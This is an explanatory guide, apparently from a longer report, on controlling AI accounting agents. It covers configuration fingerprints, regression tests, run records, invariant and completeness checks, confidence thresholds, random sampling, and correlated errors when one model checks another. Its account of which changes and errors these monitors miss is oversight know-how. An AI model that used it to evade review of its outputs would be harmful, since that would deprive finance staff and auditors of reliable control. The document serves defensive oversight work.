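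Choosing different reviewers may help more than any of this. In the experiment, workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, and were more accurate overall even though they also rejected more correct figures. The expert in Crosman's article suggests naming an "AI skeptic" each week, rotating teams and bringing in outside reviewers. But the sceptics in the experiment already distrusted AI, and assigning an accountant the role may not make them sceptical.

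Two reviewers who each catch 41 percent of the errors would together catch about 65 percent if they worked independently. They are unlikely to be independent if they see the same draft, and the second reviewer has less reason to look closely if the first signature is already on the screen. The company would get more from the second reviewer by hiding both the signature and the agent's amount from her until she has worked out her own figure.

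## Tying each approval to the version that ran

Even a perfect reviewer would have missed the machine parts that the agent split into six $8,000 accruals, because those entries never reached her. The manufacturer could have stopped them by recording the exact configuration when it approved the agent and the review procedure, then using software to compare every later run with that record. If anything differed, the software would hold the entries until someone had checked that the review procedure still suited the agent.

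Some programmers already work this way. *Loop Engineering* (Pang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents write and release code for MewDesign, a commercial design product. Each human approval names one exact version of the code. The approval counts only if the approver has the authority to give it, the version is still current, and the approval covers the requested action and system and has not been used before.

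In one case, someone changed the code 43 minutes after the previous version had passed its tests, and the old approval and test results lapsed. Nobody had to judge whether the new version was close enough to the old one. When an agent later found that the automatic tests still referred to an earlier state of the code, it stopped instead of accepting the passing results. This is a single episode, reported by the people who built the system, and Pang and colleagues don't estimate how often the system would catch an outdated approval.

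### What COSO recommends

COSO's voluntary guidance recommends that prompts, retrieval connections and data rules each have a version history, an approval process and a plan for restoring the previous version. Changes to thresholds and document collections should also have documented approval. The company should reassess the risks before any significant change affects operations, including changes by vendors, so it may need a contract that requires its vendor to announce them.

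COSO's advice to separate configuring from reviewing also applies to the record of approved settings. If the cost analyst could edit both the prompt and that record, she could approve her own change. Reviewers can still help approve changes. In one COSO example, a company tests a new version of its expense-monitoring model alongside the old one, and both the control owner and the reviewers sign off before it goes live. Under that rule, the manufacturer's accountant would learn about a prompt edit before it shortened her list, but she couldn't edit the prompt herself.

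COSO expects a fuller record when management relies on AI output. Besides the prompt, configuration and model version, the company has to document the reasoning behind any sample and how it resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to show that the control was well designed and worked. For processes with a significant impact, COSO suggests an AI "bill of materials", with logs of prompts, outputs, model settings and plug-ins. The manufacturer seems to rely on its agent for the 360 small accruals, which nobody opens, so it needs the fuller record for them.

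### Computing a fingerprint

A fingerprint, which programmers call a hash, is a short code that software computes from a text or file. The same text always gives the same code, and changing a single comma virtually always gives a different one. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character code whether the input is one sentence or a thousand pages.

A company can fingerprint each configuration item and then fingerprint the list of results:

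F = H(H(c₁), H(c₂), …, H(cₙ))

Here c₁ to cₙ are the configuration items, H is the hash function and F is the fingerprint of the whole configuration. Software compares F with the approved value to find out whether anything changed, then compares the item fingerprints to find out what. At the manufacturer, the list might look like this:

| Item | What goes into the fingerprint |
|---|---|
| Prompts | The full text of the system prompt and the monthly request, without the month's data |
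| Model | The provider, the exact model name and every setting in the request |
| Retrieval | Search settings, ranking rules and the text of each policy document |
| Tools | Each tool's description, the code of its queries and what it may change |
| Data mappings | The complete tables |
| Thresholds | The $10,000 limit and the rule for applying it |
| Output handling | The program that turns the model's answer into ledger entries |

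The last item is easy to forget. In an experiment by Khatchadourian, when the program that read the models' answers couldn't find a valid decision, it filled in a default such as "investigate". The logs did not show which decisions were defaults. A change to that program could alter the results even if the model and the prompts stayed the same.

The month's deliveries and invoices don't belong in F, because they would change it on every run. The run record stores them separately. The software also has to list the items in a fixed order and format, or F could change when the items haven't.

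The fingerprint should come from what the agent actually used, which may differ from what the settings screen displays. Khatchadourian recommends recording both the settings a company requested and those its software sent. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that, in their system, something could change between the check and the action that follows. The manufacturer can narrow that gap by copying the configuration at the start of a run, fingerprinting the copy and running the agent from it.

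### The procedure, step by step

1. List every configuration item and name its owner.
2. Test the configuration, write the review procedure for it, and have an authorised person approve the two together. The approval names the fingerprint, the version of the procedure and an expiry date.
3. At each run, compute the fingerprint and store it in the run record.
4. Compare it with the approved fingerprint. If they match, the entries go to the accountant or post, as the procedure provides.
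5. If they differ, hold all the entries, including those that would have posted without review. Alert the owner of the changed item and the owner of the review procedure.
6. Rerun stored test cases under the old and new configurations.
7. Reassess the review logic. Find out whether the right entries still reach the accountant, whether her evidence is still independent of the agent, and whether the new errors would look like the old ones.
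8. Approve the new configuration together with a procedure that fits it, or restore the old configuration and run the month again.

An IT department that stops after step 6 may know that the agent works but not whether the accountant's review works. In COSO's example of the extra work, after a vendor updates a forecasting model, a supply chain team tests the forecasts against recent results, adjusts its exception thresholds and retrains the planners who handle exceptions.

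Most holds don't have to happen during the close. If software also compares fingerprints whenever someone saves a change, the analyst gets the alert earlier, for example on the 12th of the month, when there is time to deal with it.

### Which changes need a new approval

Correcting a spelling mistake shouldn't take as much work as replacing the model. The aviation industry has faced a similar problem with the software tools it uses to certify aircraft. *DO-330*, the standard for qualifying those tools, lets a company reuse an unchanged tool in unchanged conditions. If only the operating environment changes, the company has to show that the new environment is equivalent. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) says the test is whether a change affects the relationship between the tool's output and the certification objectives, "regardless of its apparent magnitude".

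By that test, switching from "one entry per purchase order" to "one entry per order line" is a major change, because it alters which accruals the accountant sees. Moving the purchasing database to a new server can be a minor change even if it takes months, as long as it doesn't affect anything she depends on.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a fixed set of tests whenever the provider, model version, prompt template or retrieval ranking changes, or when the document collection gets a major update. For accruals, changes to tools, data mappings and thresholds should also trigger the tests.

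If the tests produce the same amounts, accounts and review list as before, the manufacturer could then let the item's owner and a second person release the held entries that day. Any other result would require the full reassessment. The person who made the change shouldn't decide which process applies.

A review may need reassessing even when the configuration hasn't changed, for instance if a supplier changes its billing schedule. *AI for ICFR* (Elggren, Qiu and Norton, 2026) advises companies to watch for sudden changes in the number of exceptions, which can come from altered settings or altered data. The approval's expiry date covers slower changes, because somebody has to look at the procedure again even if there has been no alert.

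### Rerunning test cases

Software engineers call this regression testing, which means rerunning old cases to find out whether a change broke something that used to work. The cases should cover everyday work and earlier failures. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends looking for broken rules, such as a new factual error, and ignoring differences in wording. The company can do this without understanding the model. FEI's *AI Is In Your Financial Processes. Are Your Internal Controls Ready?* describes a framework by corporate controllers and accounting leaders, which also focuses on outcomes a company can test.

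A model's answers vary even without an update, so one changed answer is weak evidence that an update did harm. An overall score, however, can hide harm concentrated in one type of entry. Suppose the manufacturer tests both configurations on 200 past accruals, 20 of them for freight. The old configuration gets 190 right, including 19 of the freight entries. The new one gets 189 right, but only 12 of the freight entries. The overall score falls only from 95 to 94.5 percent, while the error rate on freight rises from 5 to 40 percent. *CASPER* (2026) takes up a proposal by Ma and colleagues to judge changes by groups of similar cases, which would expose the problem with freight.

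The tests also need frozen data. If the agent queries the live purchasing system, a different accrual may only reflect an order that somebody has corrected since October. Khatchadourian separates these live reruns from controlled ones, in which the agent gets stored responses from its tools. Under a new configuration, the agent may make a query that has no stored response. The test needs a rule for this, such as marking the case as failed and sending it to a person.

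The team should also compare tool calls, because an agent can reach the same answer through different calls, as it did in Khatchadourian's repeated runs. Many such differences are harmless. But if the new configuration stops searching the returns list, the accruals may match in every test case that has no return, then be wrong the next time a cracked casting is sent back.

Some regressions are obvious. In the small, manual trial in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), one model wrote JavaScript when the prompt specified Python, and another wrapped its output in extra data. Faults like these would probably stop the manufacturer's posting program. Wrong accounts are more dangerous because the program would accept them.

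### A run record for one accrual

The steel castings accrual, which was $3,100 too high because a search for returns timed out, shows what a complete record contains. The codes and numbers in this record are invented, and the fingerprints are shortened.

| Field | Stored content |
|---|---|
| Run | Number 1107, started by the monthly schedule on 2 November at 08:14 |
| Configuration | Fingerprint 7c1e90ab, matching approved version 12 |
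| Model | Name in the request, name in the provider's response, and all settings sent |
| Input | Order 4471: 100 castings at $310 |
| Documents | Accounting policy, version 8, and the supplier's three latest invoices |
| First tool call | Delivery lookup for order 4471; result: 80 received |
| Second tool call | Returns search for order 4471; timed out after 30 seconds, no result, no retry |
| Model's answer | Full text, including "80 received, no returns" |
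| Proposed entry | Debit raw materials and credit accrued purchases, $24,800 |
| Review | Procedure version 5; accountant opened the order at 10:02 and approved at 10:05 without changes |
| Posting | Ledger entry 88213, 2 November at 10:06 |
| Later correction | $3,100 reduction after the supplier's invoice arrived, linked to entry 88213 |

The fingerprint matches because the configuration hadn't changed, even though the accrual is wrong. Anyone investigating the $3,100 can find the cause in the second tool call only because the record distinguishes a search that failed from one that found nothing. Khatchadourian recommends keeping that distinction and recording each retry separately from the attempt before it, so that a later success doesn't hide an earlier failure.

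The company should store each version of a prompt or policy once and link the run records to it, because a fingerprint shows only that the text changed. If the accounting policy's fingerprint changes, for example, the company can't tell from it whether somebody fixed a typo or changed the rule for freight.

Those links can make evidence much easier to find. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) describes a test with 44 run records from AI agents that develop trading strategies. An AI auditor had to find particular pieces of evidence, using the same number of lookups each time. When the files were linked and sorted by stage of work, it found all the evidence, and all 44 decisions could be replayed. It found 43.2 percent of the evidence when the same files were unsorted and 27.6 percent when it had only the final files, and no decision could be replayed in either case. A human auditor might do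 better with unsorted files, but would also take longer.

### How the control would have stopped the split entries

Suppose the analyst edits the system prompt so that the agent writes one entry per order line. At the next run, the prompt's fingerprint no longer matches, so neither does F. The software holds every entry and alerts the prompt's owner and the internal controls team, which owns the review procedure.

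The team reruns last month's data under both prompts. The totals match, but the new prompt produces 430 entries instead of 400, and the accountant's list has shrunk from 40 entries to 25. The team can see from this that the $10,000 limit no longer puts all the large orders on her list.

The team can restore the old prompt and give the analyst her cost report another way, or keep the new prompt and apply the $10,000 limit to the total for each purchase order. Under the second option, an order for three $8,000 pumps counts as $24,000 and returns to the accountant's list. The accountant then needs new instructions for comparing several entries with one order. Once the team has tested the new rule, an authorised person approves the new configuration and procedure together.

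If the company had recorded only the model version, nothing would have stopped the entries. The model was the same before and after the edit, so the record would have matched and all 430 entries would have gone through as usual. Other changes would slip past in the same way:

| Change | Model version alone | Full fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst edits the prompt | Missed | Caught |
| IT rewrites the purchasing query | Missed | Caught |
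| A manager lowers a threshold | Missed | Caught |
| The controller adds a new accounting policy | Missed | Caught |
| IT switches to a model with a new name | Caught | Caught |
| The provider changes something behind the same model name | Missed | Missed |
| A supplier switches to quarterly billing | Missed | Missed |
| A junior accountant uses an unapproved chatbot | Missed | Missed |

A company that introduces fingerprints may discover that an unapproved prompt has been running for months. Restoring the approved prompt doesn't correct the entries the unapproved one produced, which are already in the accounts. KPMG advises companies that find such problems to consider whether the problems also indicate a deficiency in their controls over financial reporting.

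### Changes that leave the fingerprint the same

A company can fingerprint only the name of a hosted model, not the model itself. Anthropic states that each model name from its 4.6 generation onwards refers to one fixed version. Some earlier models had shorter names that could move to a newer version. Even when the model is fixed, the provider can reconfigure the servers it runs on, and the faults of August 2025 came from those servers.

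Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for such changes from outside. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 hosted model services and recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible first tokens. These probabilities vary with server load, so the researchers averaged them and counted a change only when the average moved far more than usual. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the services.

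None of the 37 suspected changes involved the 19 OpenAI services the researchers tracked, and 34 affected downloadable models that other companies host. Nobody confirmed the changes. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier ones, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two said it makes changes regularly.

At GPT-4.1's prices, this hourly check would cost about 14 cents a year. It can't identify what changed, and it works only with services that reveal token probabilities. Of the services the researchers reached through OpenRouter, 23 percent did. Companies that use other services can run a few fixed test cases every day. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends such "canary" cases, along with fixed model versions and continuous monitoring. A single failure may not mean that the model has changed. In *Test Before You Deploy*,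 a database function written with Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper treats this as a sign of a silent change, but ordinary variation could also explain it.

Live data is a different problem because it is supposed to change. The purchasing system records new deliveries every day, and holding the accruals each time would make the agent useless. The company can fingerprint the query and the list of fields, but not the contents. This check will catch a missing surcharge column but will miss a supplier's new billing schedule.

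### Too many holds, and the cost of records

If the manufacturer included daily exchange rates in its fingerprint, every run would stop, and by the second week the controller would be releasing entries without looking. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) calls this approval fatigue. It recommends sorting actions by how much damage they could do and whether they can be undone, so that software blocks some, allows others and sends the rest to a person for approval. A tool that lets the agent edit purchase orders would always need approval, while a spelling correction that passes every test could go through a shorter process. But if the sorting rules become too detailed, maintaining them becomes extra work.

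People approve most of the requests that software shows them. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) cites an Anthropic figure that users of an AI coding tool accepted 93 percent of its permission requests. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The manufacturer would learn more by counting how many holds led somebody to change the configuration or the review procedure. If 50 holds in a row lead to no change, the fingerprint probably includes something it shouldn't.

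Storing accrual records costs little. At 200 kilobytes each, 400 records take up 80 megabytes a month. A bank that sorts 100,000 money-laundering alerts a month and keeps two megabytes on each would add 2.4 terabytes a year and have to keep it all searchable.

Protecting privacy is harder, because a complete record of a loan decision can include payslips and tax returns, and the log is another place they can leak from. Replacing a salary with its fingerprint gives little protection, because anyone who knows the method can fingerprint every plausible salary until one matches. The bank needs to limit who can open the records, mask details that don't affect the decision, and delete records when it no longer has to keep them.

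### Finding outdated instructions automatically

A fingerprint can show that a prompt changed, but someone still has to find every instruction the change made wrong. At the manufacturer, these instructions might be in the review procedure, the training notes and the month-end checklist. An AI system could search for them. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's case study, published in October 2026, measured how well such a search works in a software setting.

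He keeps his job applications, language study and personal administration in a collection of text files that three AI tools edit daily under shared written rules. Once a month, another AI agent compares the documentation with the files and their history. To test this audit, he used a copy of the collection from just before he corrected a batch of outdated statements. The copy contained 47 real outdated statements, and he planted 20 more errors. Three Claude models then each audited the copy three times.

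| Model | Real items found per run | Average share of real items | Average share of planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 to 18 | 26.2% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22 to 25 | 49.6% | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16 to 21 | 41.1% | 83.3% |

Opus handed its reading to Haiku helpers, which may explain why it found fewer real items than Sonnet. Repeating the audit helped only up to a point, since Sonnet's three runs together found 30 of the 47 items and all nine runs missed the same 12. The test may overstate how well the models perform, because an earlier AI audit had already found 22 of the 47.

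False alarms were rare, with eight across all nine runs, so a finance team could act on most of such an audit's findings. But a short list of findings wouldn't prove that the team's instructions are up to date. The team also shouldn't judge an audit by planted errors alone, since these were much easier to find.

The audits did best at finding items where two current files contradicted each other, together catching 30 of 37. They found two of the five items that showed up only in the files' history. Among the planted errors, the models caught wrong schedules every time but caught wrong descriptions of what a program does in only six of 18 attempts.

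Automatic checks were more dependable within their narrow scope. An agent adding a new set of instructions left outdated counts elsewhere in all three runs without a check, but corrected them in both of the runs it completed with the check. However, whenever Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a check for one kind of outdated statement, another kind turned up within nine days.

He also found that some old rules may no longer be needed. In three of the four past failures that he could replay on Claude Sonnet 5.5, the mistake didn't recur even without its fix, although three runs are too few to show that it never would. He suggests noting which model each rule was written for and retesting the rule later. His 30 replays took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. Accounting tests would take longer to prepare, but dropping a check for a mistake the agent no longer makes would save the accountant some of the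 six minutes spent on each entry.

The study covers one person's files over six weeks, so the 49.6 percent figure can't be applied to a finance department. It is probably too optimistic for the manufacturer's problem. The accountant still checks entries of $10,000 or more, as the procedure requires. But the limit assumed one entry per purchase order, and that assumption went out of date. Nobody had written it down, so an audit would have found no statement to contradict. If the procedure had included the sentence "This limit assumes one entry per purchase order", it would have conflicted with the new prompt, and an AI audit would have had a fair chance of detecting the conflict. A program that counts the entries for each order would have caught the problem every time.

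## Designing checks that catch the errors AI makes

Counting the entries for each purchase order is an invariant check, a fixed automatic test that correct output must pass. But it can't find a cracked casting or a repair recorded as new equipment. The manufacturer needs several checks because its agent can make several kinds of error and each check misses some of them.

| Error | Why the existing review misses it | A check that can catch it |
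|---|---|---|
| An order split into entries below $10,000 | The entries never reach the accountant | Invariant check: one entry per order |
| "No returns" after a search that timed out | The order and the entry both show 80 castings | Invariant check: every required search finished |
| A consultant's $12,000 of work with no entry | She has nothing to compare | Completeness test |
| A repair recorded as new equipment | The amount is right | Re-performance |
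| A payment credited to the wrong customer with a score of 98 | High scores skip the exception queue | Random sample of automatic postings |
| Freight accruals that are always slightly too high | Each amount looks reasonable | Later comparison with invoices |

### Invariant checks

An invariant check needs the agent's output, a rule and sometimes a reference table. A program applies the rule to every entry and holds any that fail. For example, a rule can require that the account exists, or that the accruals for an order don't exceed its unbilled amount. Another can require that the net amount plus tax on an invoice equals the total. If a model misreads a net amount of $1,000 as $7,000 but reads the $200 of tax and the $1,200 total correctly, the entry fails this check.

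Rules can also cover how the agent worked. A rule against posting an entry when a required search has failed would have held the castings accrual, because the run record shows that the returns search timed out. Other rules can test the data before the agent uses it. In COSO's example of the wrong currency conversion, the company added an automatic check of exchange rates every morning.

But an entry can obey every rule and still be wrong. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built at the Singapore bank OCBC, that estimates whether a model has read each document field correctly. Format and arithmetic rules added little to its accuracy, because the wrong values usually had a valid format. The test documents also lacked identifiers with built-in check digits, such as international bank account numbers. Check digits catch most typing errors,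 but a valid account number can still belong to the wrong supplier.

Invariant checks are still a good place to start. They cost little to run, cover all 400 accruals and remain reliable at month-end, when human reviewers get tired. The manufacturer can also add a rule whenever it finds an error that a rule could have caught.

### Completeness tests

A completeness test starts from the source records instead of the agent's list, and checks that each record led to an entry.

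Suppose the warehouse's delivery log shows 412 October deliveries without an invoice, and the agent proposed 400 accruals, one for each delivery it found. Software pairs the two lists and leaves 12 deliveries for the accountant. She finds that the company returned nine in full and owes nothing for them, but the other three need accruals. The log has to come straight from the warehouse. If she gets her list from the same purchasing query as the agent, and IT has rewritten that query to exclude partly invoiced deliveries, the same costs will be missing from both lists.

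The test misses any cost that isn't in the log, such as the work of the consultant an engineer hired by phone. To find those costs, she also needs to check invoices that arrive in early November for October work, which would include the consultant's if it comes before the books close. She also needs a list of suppliers that normally bill every month, which would have shown a gap when one of them switched to quarterly billing.

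When software combines or converts data, COSO similarly recommends reconciling the raw data with the result. Comparing the totals would have exposed the missing fuel surcharges, but comparing the number of records would not have, because every shipment was in both datasets.

### Re-performance

To re-perform an entry, the accountant works from the source records and the accounting policy. The software should hide the agent's entry until she has worked out the amount, account and month, so she doesn't anchor on its answer. She also has to find the documents herself, because a link from the agent might lead her to the same outdated contract the agent used.

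This is the best of these checks for wrong accounts and misread contracts. It misses facts that no record contains, and errors that she and the agent both make, such as following an old policy left in the folder. It is also slow; if each accrual takes 15 minutes to rebuild, all 400 would take 100 hours. The manufacturer could save it for entries that need judgement and for a random sample of the rest.

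COSO describes human review as ranging from full re-performance to "risk-based sampling of exceptions". A company that samples only exceptions will check only items its system has already flagged. COSO also recommends that companies periodically redo automated reconciliations by hand, which can expose wrong matches that the system did not flag.

### Confidence thresholds

COSO's reconciliation agent can post a match without review only if the match scores above a tested threshold. To test a threshold, a company runs the agent on past items whose right answers it knows, groups the results by score and counts the errors in each group. It can then choose the lowest threshold that keeps errors among the automatic postings within its limit.

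Suppose the reconciliation team tests its agent on 2,000 past matches that people have verified (the numbers are invented):

| Score | Matches | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95–100 | 1,700 | 17 | 99% |
| 90–94 | 120 | 18 | 85% |
| 85–89 | 80 | 24 | 70% |
| Below 85 | 100 | 50 | 50% |

A score is calibrated if it matches how often items with that score are right, so about 95 percent of the items that score 95 should be right. This agent's scores below 95 are too high. About 92 percent of the matches that score from 90 to 94 should be right, but only 85 percent are.

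The table also shows the effect of the manager lowering the threshold from 95 to 85. At 10,000 matches a month, her team had 1,000 fewer to review, but 210 of those 1,000 were wrong, so the number of wrong matches posted without review rose from 85 a month to 295. If she had taken the scores at face value, she would have expected only about 100 errors among the 1,000.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends choosing the threshold on one set of documents and testing it on another, without relaxing it after seeing the errors. It also treats the number of items people can review as a fixed limit. If no threshold keeps both errors and workload within their limits, the system doesn't qualify for automatic processing. By that rule, a manager who can accept at most 85 errors a month, but whose team can't review 1,500 items, needs more reviewers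 or a better agent.

### Where the score comes from

Asking the model how sure it is is the easiest way to get a score, but the score may be of little use. Jin and colleagues tested this on invoices and advertising orders. With errors limited to 10 percent, they could automatically approve only 0.1 to 7.0 percent of the fields based on the models' own confidence.

They then built a score from other evidence, including how legible the text was, whether the value was in the same place as on similar documents, and whether a second model read the same value. With this score, they could approve 49 to 72 percent of the fields at the same 10 percent error limit. That is a large improvement, but the limit would be far too high for payments. At a 5 percent limit, they could approve only 28 percent of the fields on real invoices.

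Self-reported confidence did better in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), which tested models on marking students' short answers. It was the best calibrated of the three kinds of score studied, but even in the best runs, only 11 to 20 percent of the marks qualified for automatic use at a 5 percent error limit.

A calibrated score can also be useless for deciding which matches to review. If an agent is right 80 percent of the time and gives every match a score of 80, its scores are perfectly calibrated but don't show which matches are more likely to be wrong. Alves and Vermeersch (2026) found a similar problem in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*. Their model's self-reported scores took only eight different values across 10,705 answers, and accepting only answers scored at least 50 percent raised accuracy from 80 to just 82 percent.

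The researchers also trained a score on the model's internal calculations. At the same cut-off, 95 percent of the accepted answers were right, and the gate accepted 76 percent of all the right answers, but this score was worse calibrated than the self-reported one. The study used one small model and mostly one set of reading questions, so the percentages are weak evidence of how the gate would perform in accounting.

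A company can fix poor calibration by relabelling the scores, for example by treating a 92 as an 85, but relabelling doesn't help if right and wrong answers get the same score. *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (2026) puts more weight on calibration, because a cut-off of 80 limits errors only if about 80 percent of the items with that score are right. A finance team needs both properties, but it should check first that the score separates right answers from wrong ones.

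The best scoring method in that study also changed with the type of financial document and the model. A team that tested a threshold on bank statements therefore needs to test it again before using it on invoices, and after any change to the configuration. The team can rerun the 2,000 verified matches, rebuild the table and check a sample of the new automatic postings.

COSO also suggests monitoring the distribution of scores. If the share of matches scoring above 95 jumps from 85 to 93 percent in a month, the agent may have improved, or it may just be assigning higher scores. No threshold catches a wrong match that scores 98, or a transaction the agent never tried to match.

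### Random samples of automatic postings

A random sample can find errors that the agent made with high confidence. Software picks some entries at random, and the accountant re-performs each one. Every entry, including the 360 small ones, needs the same chance of being picked. The agent shouldn't pick the entries, and neither should the accountant, who might avoid suppliers with messy paperwork.

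Suppose she checks 60 of the 400 accruals and finds no errors. That doesn't prove that there are none. If a share p of the accruals are wrong, the chance that n random picks are all correct is about (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 accruals with no errors found, the limit is about 4.9 percent, or roughly 19 errors in 400. If she had found one error, the limit would have been about 7.7 percent, or 31 errors. The reconciliation team would need to check 299 matches and find no errors to lower its limit to 1 percent, which would still allow up to 85 errors among the 8,500 matches it posts automatically each month.

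Suppose somebody changed the agent's configuration halfway through the month, and 30 of her 60 accruals came after the change. The 60 are still a fair sample of October as a whole. But next month the agent will run only in the new configuration, and only the 30 later accruals are evidence of how it performs there. With no errors in those 30, the upper limit on the error rate is about 9.5 percent, or 38 errors in next month's 400 accruals.

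The formula also assumes she recognises every error she sees. If she catches 80 percent of them, a clean sample of 60 supports a limit of about 6.1 percent, or 24 errors. If she rushes and catches 40 percent, the limit is about 12 percent, or 49 errors.

A sample can also miss a problem in one type of entry. If a tenth of the accruals are for freight, her sample will contain about six of them. Even if all six are correct, as many as 39 percent of the freight accruals could be wrong. After a change that affects freight, she should take a separate sample of freight entries. Even a large sample won't include a cost that the agent left out, because that cost isn't on the list.

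### Later comparison with actual results

Once a supplier's invoice arrives, software can compare it with the accrual and send large differences to a person. COSO calls this hindsight analysis and recommends it for forecasts. It would also suit the manufacturer's 360 small accruals, because the company receives the invoices anyway.

The comparison is good at finding steady bias. If freight accruals average 6 percent too high, no single entry looks strange, but the pattern is clear after 50 invoices. The company should track both the average difference and the average size of the differences. If half the accruals are 10 percent too high and half are 10 percent too low, the average difference is zero, but the average size is 10 percent. The software can also flag October invoices that have no accrual, which would reveal the consultant's missing $12,000 accrual.

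The results arrive late, sometimes after the company has published its accounts. An invoice confirms the amount but not which account it belongs in, so a repair recorded as equipment would pass. If the agent reads the invoices too, it could misread a delivery note and an invoice in the same way and confirm its own error. Some decisions have no later result to compare. For example, a bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan.

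### When two checks miss the same errors

Suppose one check misses 40 percent of errors and another misses 30 percent. If the misses are independent, the second check misses 30 percent of the errors that got past the first, so both miss 12 percent (0.40 × 0.30). But if the second check misses only errors that the first also misses, both miss 30 percent. Of 20 errors in the accruals, about two or three would get through in the first case and six in the second.

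Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the cases in between:

joint misses = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is zero if the misses are independent. The written answers of the tested model pairs had an average correlation of 0.25. With miss rates of 40 and 30 percent, that correlation would give a joint miss rate of about 17.6 percent, or between three and four of the 20 errors.

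Two checks can also catch more errors together than two independent checks would, if each tends to catch what the other misses. Comparing amounts with orders misses costs that were never entered, while a completeness test is designed to find them. A company may therefore gain more from adding a mediocre check of a new kind than from repeating its best one.

### A second model as the checker

The second model should get the source documents and the accounting policy, but not the first model's answer or explanation. It proposes its own amount and account, and software sends any disagreement to the accountant. This can catch misreadings and odd choices that only one model makes, but it misses cases where both models make the same error.

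COSO lists comparing independent models as one way to validate AI output. A second model can also read all 400 accruals when the accountant can't. In Jin and colleagues' test on real invoices, adding a second model raised the share of fields they could approve at a 5 percent error limit from about 21 to 28 percent. They used the second model alongside other evidence, so the result doesn't show that two models would be enough by themselves.

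Germer (2026), in *The $290,000 proof that AI cannot audit itself*, objects to using AI to check AI, pointing to large firms' recent failures to control invented content. UK business leaders already use one AI to check another, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*. In the survey she reports, 56 percent said they had made a major decision based on an AI insight that turned out to be wrong or misleading. The survey doesn't show whether a second AI had checked those insights.

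The objection has more support from tests of how often models make the same mistakes:

| Source | What the models did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 71 models answered multiple-choice questions | When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time; chance would give 33% |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 15 models answered legal questions | Models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time |
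| Kohli | Nine models judged how pairs of sentences relate | When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time |
| Chen | 67 models solved maths problems | All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of problems |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Three models made forecasts | Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77 |

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. When one model marked another's answers, it scored models less accurate than itself too highly, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A better checker may therefore make fewer errors, but the remaining ones could be harder to catch with another model.

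Adding more models doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of the 15 models had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions. But a majority vote was right only 84.3 percent of the time, while the best model alone scored 90.5 percent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

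effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. For nine models with a correlation of 0.391, the formula gives 2.18. A finance team that pays for nine models might get about as much information as from two independent ones.

Choosing a checker from a different company helps little on average. Gorbett and colleagues paired models from the same family and from different families, using two methods to read the models' internal calculations instead of their written answers. Mixing families lowered the share of false claims that both models accepted from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with one method, but raised it from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with the other. The share varied much more between individual pairs, from 0.5 to 29 percent, so a company should test the pair it plans to use.

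None of these studies tested accounting entries, and they may exaggerate the problem. Multiple-choice questions offer only a few wrong answers to share, while an accountant might choose from 500 accounts. Kohli's test deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, based the maths figure on just 17 problems that every model failed, and newer models would probably solve some of them. But when he asked science questions without multiple-choice options, shared failure became more common. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) may be the most relevant to accruals, because forecasts and accruals are both estimates. It puts the usual correlation between human forecasters' errors at only 0.1 to 0.3.

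The evidence supports using a second model to flag entries but not to clear them. If two models disagree about an account, at least one is wrong, and the accountant knows where to look. If they agree, the entry should still be subject to the same random sampling and later comparison as any other.

The manufacturer could plant 50 errors to measure how often both AI checkers miss the same ones. If the first checker misses 20, the second misses 15, and nine of those errors get past both, the joint miss rate is 18 percent. With the same individual miss rates, independent checkers would both miss about six.

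Gorbett and colleagues also suggest a test that needs no known answers. The company can ask each model whether a statement is true, and separately whether its opposite is true. For example, it could ask whether a delivery arrived by 31 October, and then whether it arrived after that date. A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one. In their tests, such contradictions exposed 30 to 78 percent of the errors that two models shared in their written answers. The test can't find the rest, because those answers were consistent but wrong.

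### Reviewing before or after an action

Some checks work only after the agent has acted, so the company has to decide which actions can go ahead without a person. COSO advises companies to consider how much harm an error could do, how fast it could spread and how hard it would be to detect. It also matters whether anyone can undo the action.

| Action | When to review | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Paying a new supplier | Before | The money may be impossible to recover |
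| Editing a purchase order | Before | The accountant uses orders as evidence |
| Posting a small accrual | After, but before the accounts are final | It is easy to reverse, and an invoice may soon show the right amount |
| Closing a money-laundering alert | Before, with a random sample reopened later | A wrong decision may never come to light |

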